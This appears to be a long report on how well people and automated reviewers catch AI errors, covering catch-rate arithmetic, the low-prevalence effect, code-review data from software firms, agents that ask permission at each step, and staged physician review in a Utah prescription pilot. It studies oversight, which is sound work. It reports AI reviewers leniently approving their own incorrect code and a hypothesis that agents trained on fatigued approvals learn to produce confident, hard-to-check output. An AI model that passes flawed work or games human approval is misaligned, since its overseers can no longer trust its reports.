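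An experiment with mammograms comes closer to measuring s. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

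| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column slightly understates the catch rate, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. If we use its values as s in the formula p(1 − rs), with a 5% error rate and full review, 2.7% of outputs are still wrong after review by the most experienced group and 4.0% after review by the least experienced, compared with 1% when s = 80%.

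### A coding agent whose work looked finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers, so the study did not test expert reviewers. Each participant had six tasks, and the agent's code was correct in two of them. In two more, the code contained a mistake that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

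One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They recognised another four without managing to fix them, which makes the catch rate 45%. Few of the failures came from skipping review altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but it was often the wrong kind:

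| What happened to the 43 defects that remained | Cases |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the compulsory test | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tests for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, which the participant didn't notice | 5 |
| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 |

In 34 of these 43 cases, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which reviews to repeat. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. On average, the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

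Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Presumably some of the extra time went to the repair itself. Even if careful checking takes twice as long, it can be worthwhile, because when c and s both double, the cost per error caught, c/(ps), stays the same and the operator removes twice as many errors.

The 39% is also an average over programmers and defects that varied widely. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate was 75% on the billing task and 8% on the hardest one. These reviewers would fix very few of a system's mistakes if those mistakes resembled the hardest defect.

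The order of the tasks may have mattered too. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct output came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a single correct output is enough to make people relax. A reviewer of a system with a 1% error rate sees an average of 99 correct outputs between errors.

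### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for two decades in airport security and cancer screening, where well under 1% of bags or scans contain what the screener is looking for. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. A leading explanation is that people demand more evidence before they call something a target and stop searching sooner.

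Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues point to studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. *The message matters* cites an estimate that 20–40% of breast cancers go unnoticed at initial screening, and research in which rarity was identified as one cause of expert mammographers' misses.

Pooling several people's judgements can cause more cases to be missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes among seven students missed even more.

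If each of three reviewers independently catches 30% of errors, at least two of them will catch a given error only about 22% of the time, while at least one will catch it 66% of the time. When errors are rare, an operator who pays for several reviews should therefore follow up every flag instead of taking a vote, and accept the extra false alarms.

The effect also changes what an operator gains from a better model. The table assumes full review at $20 per output and a loss of $1,000 per error. The 50% catch rate is close to the students' result but is only an illustration.

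| True error rate (p) | Catch rate (s) | Errors that remain | Cost per error caught | Review pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% | $500 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | $2,500 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | $4,000 | 4.0% |

If the catch rate stayed at 80%, a model with a fifth of the errors would give a service with a fifth of the errors. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the service's errors would fall only by half. A smaller improvement in the model could make the service worse. If the model's error rate halves from 5% to 2.5% while the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the error rate after review rises from 1% to 1.25%. The service improves only if the model's error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewers' miss rate rises.

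How far the low-prevalence effect applies to AI review depends partly on whether reviewers get feedback. Several experiments found the effect only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was there, so people come to expect none. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues tested experts and novices on blood cells. Feedback made both groups more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when such cells were rare, and without feedback neither group changed significantly. In some other classification tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to call something a target as targets grew rarer.

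Reviewers of AI output often get little feedback, but this may not protect them from the effect. The students whom Epping and colleagues describe got no feedback during the main experiment either, though the researchers told them before each block what proportion of the cells was cancerous. An operator who tells reviewers that the system is right 99% of the time gives them the same kind of information. Most of these experiments involve spotting something in an image, and the effect may be larger or smaller for someone who reads a contract or a patient's record.

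### When the machine is better than the person

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their own professions, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results on a scale up to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

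Merali also graded the models' unaided work on the tasks that required only analysis and writing. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.3 with it, and the average with AI had no detectable relation to the model's training compute. Participants improved on drafts from the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 unaided, but made the strongest models' work worse. An average participant with the best model would probably have earned more by submitting its answer unchanged.

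Participants in this experiment were producing work with a chatbot's help and could rewrite, shorten or ignore what it gave them, whereas a reviewer who approves an output leaves it as it is. They may also have stopped once the work seemed good enough, and working faster raised their earnings per minute. Popular accounts therefore go too far when they present the experiment as a trial of human review.

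The experiment is still a reminder that the remaining-error formula omits the harm reviewers do to correct outputs. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and reviewers fix half of those. They also flag 3% of the correct outputs, and replace a third of these with wrong answers. Review then corrects 0.5% of outputs but introduces errors into about 1%, raising the error rate from 1% to about 1.5%. As the model improves, it becomes more important for an operator to know how often reviewers raise false alarms and what happens after they do.

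*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI has got it wrong. The combination also tended to do worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved choosing between options. The results for tasks that involved creating something were more promising, but there were far fewer of them.

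In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' assessments.

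These radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice. The results may differ from those of the physicians' trial because these radiologists saw only probabilities, while ChatGPT wrote recommendations in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

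Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This is a reason for operators to escalate some cases to an expert who doesn't see the AI's answer, rather than have an expert glance over every output. The cases that the AI handles alone would still need the random sample described earlier.

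### What reduces misses, and at what cost

Reviewers can be made to think before they see or accept the AI's answer, for instance by having to give their own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance on AI, but users rated it worse than easier interfaces. The main drawback is the time it takes, because a reviewer who must reach an independent answer does most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

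An independent judgement can still be worth its higher cost when errors are expensive. Suppose a quick review costs $20 and catches 50% of errors, while an independent judgement costs $40 and catches 90%. If 5% of outputs contain an error and each missed error costs $1,000, both methods cost an average of $45 per output, including the losses from missed errors. If each missed error costs $2,000, the average is $70 for the quick review and $50 for the independent judgement.

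Other AI systems can warn reviewers while taking up little human time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information did 7.6 percentage points better in diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

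The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The researchers also planted the errors. Three other models may easily spot a planted mistake but miss one that language models tend to share, like the shared answers in Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions. The cues could therefore help less with natural errors.

Making verification faster lowers c without necessarily raising s. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They also felt more confident, which is a disadvantage without a matching gain in accuracy. An operator who already reviews every output would save money and get the same reliability, while one who reviews a sample could use the saved time to review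 more outputs and catch more errors.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several inexpensive measures that failed to remove the effect in experiments: showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, filming them during the search, and making them wait before answering. Having two people search the same image produced mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's decision do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

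Planting known targets worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, only 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. It worked about equally well whether the researchers scattered the extra images through the session or grouped them in the middle. The students also spent about 8% longer on real images without a target.

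Planted errors can improve the catch rate as well as measure it, but improving it takes far more of them. The 50 planted images, all with targets, raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, an operator would have to add 32 planted errors for every 100 real outputs, which makes review about a third more expensive. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared among the planted images. Planting familiar errors would therefore probably do little to help reviewers catch a new kind.

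The same finding complicates measuring catch rates with seeded errors. If 4% of the outputs under review are seeded errors and only 0.1% of the rest are wrong, reviewers see about 40 seeded errors for each real one. The measured catch rate may hold only while the operator keeps seeding errors that often.

Epping and colleagues tested a variant on a medical crowdsourcing platform. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers also labelled practice images with known answers and got feedback on them. When half of the practice images were cancerous instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and a statistical correction of the pooled probabilities improved the results further. Asking for a probability takes hardly any extra time, and it records the doubts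 of a reviewer who thinks an output is probably fine, which a yes-or-no answer leaves out.

Operators can also pay reviewers for the errors they find. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

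If reviewers are paid a bounty for each error they find, the bounty must rise as errors become rarer. Suppose the operator wants a reviewer to earn an average of $5 in bounties per output, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. At an error rate of 5%, the bounty must be $125. At 0.1% it must be $6,250, and a reviewer could check a thousand outputs without earning a bounty. Paying for seeded errors as well would make the rewards smaller and more regular. A bounty also encourages reviewers to flag outputs they doubt are wrong, so someone else would have to confirm each error before the operator pays.

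### From one session to months of review

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and errors were far more common than in a typical deployed system. Half of the recommendations given to the physicians' flawed-advice group contained planted errors, as did 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. Two-thirds of the coding agent's first attempts were defective. If people become less watchful when errors are rare, catch rates could be lower in daily work than in the experiments.

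However, a doctor or engineer who is responsible for the outcome might check more carefully than the participants in these experiments did. The physicians diagnosed fictitious patients, and missed defects in the coding study harmed nobody. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt too low-stakes to justify more effort.

People can also improve when they find out what they missed. In the coding study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but recognised defects more often when they did. Their confidence hardly changed. Giving reviewers of a deployed system the same feedback would take more expert time, because someone would have to find the errors they missed.

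A single session can't reproduce effects that appear only over months. Reviewers may tire of approving one request after another from an AI agent, and endoscopists who work with AI may become less skilled at working without it, as later sections discuss. The three-month study of chest X-rays by Luis and colleagues followed the same readers over time, but without planted errors. None of the experiments described here planted errors in the same experts' work for months, so none measured the catch rate after half a year on the job.

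## Field data from software: when output grows faster than reviewers

Software companies keep long records of daily review, which those experiments lack. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a "pull request", which colleagues can inspect, discuss and approve before the change becomes part of the main code. This inspection, called code review, is a form of review before release.

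Code-hosting services log every pull request, comment and approval, so researchers can see how reviewers responded as AI tools increased the amount of code. Because the logs don't record which approved changes were wrong, researchers can learn much more from them about the review share, r, than about the catch rate, s.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked each engineer to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged into the main code. The company set no spending limit on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

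The company met its target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. He and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months as a baseline. In their main estimate, a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused.

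The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because more people were writing code as well. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

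For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 at the end. Given the shares above, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, the number that someone approved without comment rose from 50 to about 155, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed comments, and they handled the extra work by approving more changes without them. A reviewer may read a correct change closely and have nothing to add, so a silent approval isn't necessarily careless. But these reviewers had twice as many changes to read, and the changes were longer.

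Detailed review also got slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered sooner because a growing share skipped detailed review. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

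Human review declined across the company's code as a whole, and reviewers didn't single out AI-written changes for less attention. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. After the target was set, AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

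### Why a flat revert rate is hard to interpret

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because the change broke something. As human review declined, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious errors, that share should have risen. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

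One explanation is that much of the human review was unnecessary. Reviewers may have caught few errors that mattered, or automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. If so, the company saved expert time without making its software less reliable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) partly supports this view. In popular open-source projects, pull requests from coding agents contained no more security "smells" than pull requests from people did, where a smell is a pattern that often signals a vulnerability. The agents' pull requests also needed no more follow-up work per line. The agents may have written unusually cautious code, or people may have given them easier tasks.

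Another explanation is that reverts are too coarse a measure to show what the company lost. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. AI also makes repairs easier, so developers may now repair faults that they would once have reverted. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code.

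An average can also hide large differences between tools. *Not All Agents Are Equal* compared five coding agents against the same human baseline. The odds of a revert ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times the baseline for the worst.

The formula for remaining errors, p(1 − rs), can be used to estimate roughly how much reverts should have risen. Suppose reverts are proportional to the errors that get past human review, and that only r changed, from 0.89 to 0.68. With a catch rate of 80%, the remaining errors would rise by 58%, which would be hard to miss. With a catch rate of 45%, as in the coding-agent experiment described earlier, they would rise by only 16%. That would raise a revert rate of, say, 2.0% to 2.3%, and automated review could easily cancel the difference.

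The flat revert rate is therefore good evidence that either human reviewers had not been catching most serious errors or something replaced the reviewers. Reviewers may still have been catching a useful minority of those errors, and the flat rate is only weak evidence against that.

The company could settle the question with an experiment in which it chooses pull requests at random for human review, merges the rest after automated checks alone, and records failures for many months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 2.0% to 2.3%, it would need about 37,000 pull requests in each group, or more than ten months of its average output.

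A cheaper study would ask experienced engineers to examine a few hundred merged changes without telling them which ones a human had already reviewed. Planted defects would show how carefully people read the changes they approve without comment. Records that trace each outage to the change that caused it would show whether the most harmful errors had become more common. He and colleagues had none of these data and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

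### Firms that put more people on review

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied many more companies, using data from Jellyfish, a service that firms use to analyse their engineering work. They compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, taking advantage of the different adoption dates. The November 2026 version of the paper covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a podcast episode about it. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these changes after firms adopted coding agents:

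| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on writing code | −22.7% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

These firms responded differently from the firm that He and colleagues studied. Their reviewers took longer and wrote more comments on each change, and the firms moved labour from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to extra code by approving it without checking it properly, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper.

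The size of the increase in pull requests may explain much of the difference. A firm can keep up with a 36% rise by raising review labour by 43%. The company studied by He and colleagues would have had to triple its review labour, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers as before. It also had a public target for merged pull requests but none for the depth of review.

Woodruff also cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious outages. Like the flat revert rate, the flat number of bug reports is evidence against a large and obvious decline in quality, but not against a small or slow one.

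Firms also can't expand review quickly by hiring. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. New engineers need time to learn a program before they can judge changes to it, so the cost per review, c, is higher for a newcomer than the wages for the review time alone.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar conclusion from software that developers released. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. Producers still need people for the parts of the job that AI has not taken over. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps didn't rise.

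Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. These projections show why managers will want to shorten review. Woodruff warns that a manager who looks only at approval times can't tell whether reviewers have become better at understanding changes or have stopped reading them.

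### Which changes go unreviewed

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent to ones that people wrote alone, in the same public open-source projects over the same period. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those written with AI had no comment or review from a person other than the submitter, compared with 19.8% of those written without it. The published counts can also be compared by how much of the project's existing code the submitter had written.

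| Submitter | No outside human feedback, with AI | No outside human feedback, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of existing contributors | 61% | 15% |
| Bottom half of existing contributors | 58% | 23% |
| No existing code in the project | 87% | 23% |

People who had written none of the existing code received the least feedback on their AI-assisted changes, although they presumably knew the code least well. Projects merged these changes after an average of just over four hours, compared with 3.7 days for changes the same group wrote without AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been simple, but they didn't test this. The feedback count also omits cases where a maintainer reads a change and merges it without leaving a comment or formal review.

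By contrast, fewer than 2% of the merged pull requests that agents submitted under their own accounts lacked human feedback. The way the researchers counted may partly explain this. When a developer starts an agent, the developer's comments count as outside review if the agent submits under its own account, but as the author's own comments if the work appears under the developer's name.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. People review agent-written changes independently more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is usually more informative about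 reliability, since the person who gave the agent its instructions may share any misunderstanding in them.

The same researchers found that review of agents' work had become more common. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the roughly 14% normal for human-written ones. They note a contrasting study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if more projects now require a review while experienced reviewers put less effort into each one.

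Bodkin and colleagues found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as the amount of code increased in leading open-source AI projects. They wrote far fewer per line on code from automated accounts. Comments per line don't show what share of changes people reviewed, since a long change may get no more comments than a short one.

### Agents that ask permission at each step

Code review usually happens after an agent has finished a change. Many agents also ask the user for permission while they work, for instance before running a command. In principle, this lets the user stop a harmful action before it happens.

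Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that under this design "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who wants to get a task done must also judge whether each step is correct and safe, how it fits the agent's plan and what it might lead to. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than the user can read them. After many routine requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the researchers call approval fatigue. Their own skills also fade, as Bainbridge had warned.

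Approving every step takes a lot of time, even for an attentive user. Suppose one step in 1,000 is harmful, each step takes ten seconds to check, and the user catches half of the harmful ones. The user would then have to check 2,000 steps on average to catch one harmful step, which would take about five and a half hours. The experiments on rare targets suggest that the user would soon catch fewer than half.

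Mitchell and colleagues also argue that user fatigue could affect training. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals would teach agents to produce more output like that, which would make errors harder to notice. The paper doesn't measure this effect in a deployed agent.

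Their case combines older research on automation with developers' own accounts and studies of AI use in other kinds of work. They cite no measurement of how many bad steps the same users catch in their first week and after several months. They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while a longer plan is under way. People may still adapt, though this difference makes it harder.

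The remedies they propose would save attention for decisions that need it. An organisation can specify which actions an agent may take alone, or have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present the whole unit for review. In the example above, suppose a rule let 90% of the steps through without review, all of them harmless. One in 100 of the remaining steps would then be harmful, and the user would catch one for every 33 minutes of checking. The saving depends on the rule being right, since nobody would review a harmful step that it let through.

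Other proposals are meant to keep reviewers alert. Some have already been described, such as planting errors and asking users for their own view first. Users could also rotate between tasks and regularly do some work without AI. Organisations could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it.

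Some AI developers now supervise whole tasks in their own work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Anthropic defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the human to understand the outputs. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

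### Replacing human readers with tests and automated reviewers

If people can't read all the code, companies could drop human review and rely on tests and AI reviewers, which can check every change within minutes and don't get tired. Human review is also easier to match than it may seem, since participants in the coding-agent experiment recognised fewer than half of the silent defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now replace human inspection. Its most direct evidence is their progress on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. An early system based on GPT-4 resolved about 1.7% of the issues, and by late 2025 the best agents resolved more than 70% of those in a curated subset.

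These scores show that agents can write changes that pass a project's tests. Reviewing is a different job, which includes noticing when the tests don't cover something important. An agent could do very well on the benchmark and still approve code with the kind of silent defect that participants in the experiment missed.

Results from daily use are less encouraging than the benchmark scores. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) analysed 3,109 open-source pull requests and estimated how much of each automated review was useful "signal" rather than noise. Twelve of the 13 review agents averaged less than 60% signal. Developers have to read the unhelpful comments too, which uses up some of the time that automated review saves. Chowdhury and Ferdous recommend using these tools alongside human reviewers.

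*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used a survey to check whether developers who used AI for review had less trouble with the volume of code. The results didn't support the idea that AI review removes the problem, but the survey measured what developers found difficult, not how many errors they caught. The most common use of AI in review, reported by 79%, was to help a person understand a pull request. This may make human review faster or better, but it doesn't replace the reviewer.

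A more basic problem is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed matched pairs of correct and incorrect programs written by themselves and by one another. Three GPT models caught 18–32% of their own incorrect programs but 48–63% of those written by other models.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because the same three reviewers also rejected 45–61% of other models' correct programs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are wrong, and a reviewer catches 55% of the wrong ones and rejects 53% of the correct ones. Both rates are near the middle of their ranges. The reviewer would flag about 28 wrong changes and 504 correct ones, so only about 5% of the flagged changes would be wrong, the same share as in all 1,000. A person who read only the flagged changes would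 find errors no faster than by choosing changes at random. Ordinary pull requests may be easier to judge than these programs, so a company should measure both rates on its own code.

The other seven models showed less favouritism towards their own work, or no detectable favouritism, but they accepted many incorrect programs regardless of which model wrote them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own incorrect programs and 75% of other models' incorrect programs. For GLM-5.3, the figures were 98% and 94%. An operator who saw few rejections from such a reviewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code was good.

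Running tests did not remove the problem either. In 94–98% of the reviews, the reviewing model wrote tests that ran and exercised the code. Counting only those reviews changed none of the rates by more than two percentage points. If a model has misunderstood what a program should do, it can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the faulty program will pass. Tests are a more independent check when someone who knows what the software is for writes them.

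*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one company's model reviews the finished work of another company's coding agent. A pilot with 20 paired tasks showed that such reviews can find important problems, but the pilot was far too small to measure reliably what share of problems they catch. The researchers also found that software could count a cancelled review as complete. Companies that report how many changes receive automated review should therefore check that each review took place.

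He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Examining a random sample of the unreviewed changes would show whether that decision was sound, provided the examiners still understand the program.

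Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly, through comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work and question the team responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI assistance. If the team failed, development and any release that depended on the work would stop until the team could show that it understood the work. Auditing only a sample would take less time than reading every change, but preparing for an audit would take time from the same engineers who already have too little for review.

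## Staged medical deployments: reducing physician review as evidence grows

In software, review sometimes shrank because output grew. Some medical deployments instead set the reductions in advance. Doctors check everything at first, then less as the system builds up a good record. Someone still has to decide how long that record must be and who may judge it. A pilot of AI prescription renewals in Utah has required public decisions on both questions.

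### The Utah pilot

Doctronic's AI health assistant began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. The law does not ordinarily let software do this. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system may only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

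A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the prescription against pharmacies' dispensing records in the Surescripts network. The AI then asks about the drug's effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. It approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and refers the case to a physician if it is complex or the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

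The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the plan for reducing review. All parties signed it in October 2025, although the word "Draft" is still in its title.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
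| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Under the signed terms, physicians still check every renewal in phase 2, so the company saves no physician time until phase 3. Patients wait less in phase 2 than in phase 1, but an error can reach them before a physician sees it. Press accounts of phase 2 differ. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company would sample only 10% of cases in that phase.

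The state has since made phase 2 harder to reach. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, advancing previously required 250 filled prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the Office must approve the move.

### What would bring full review back

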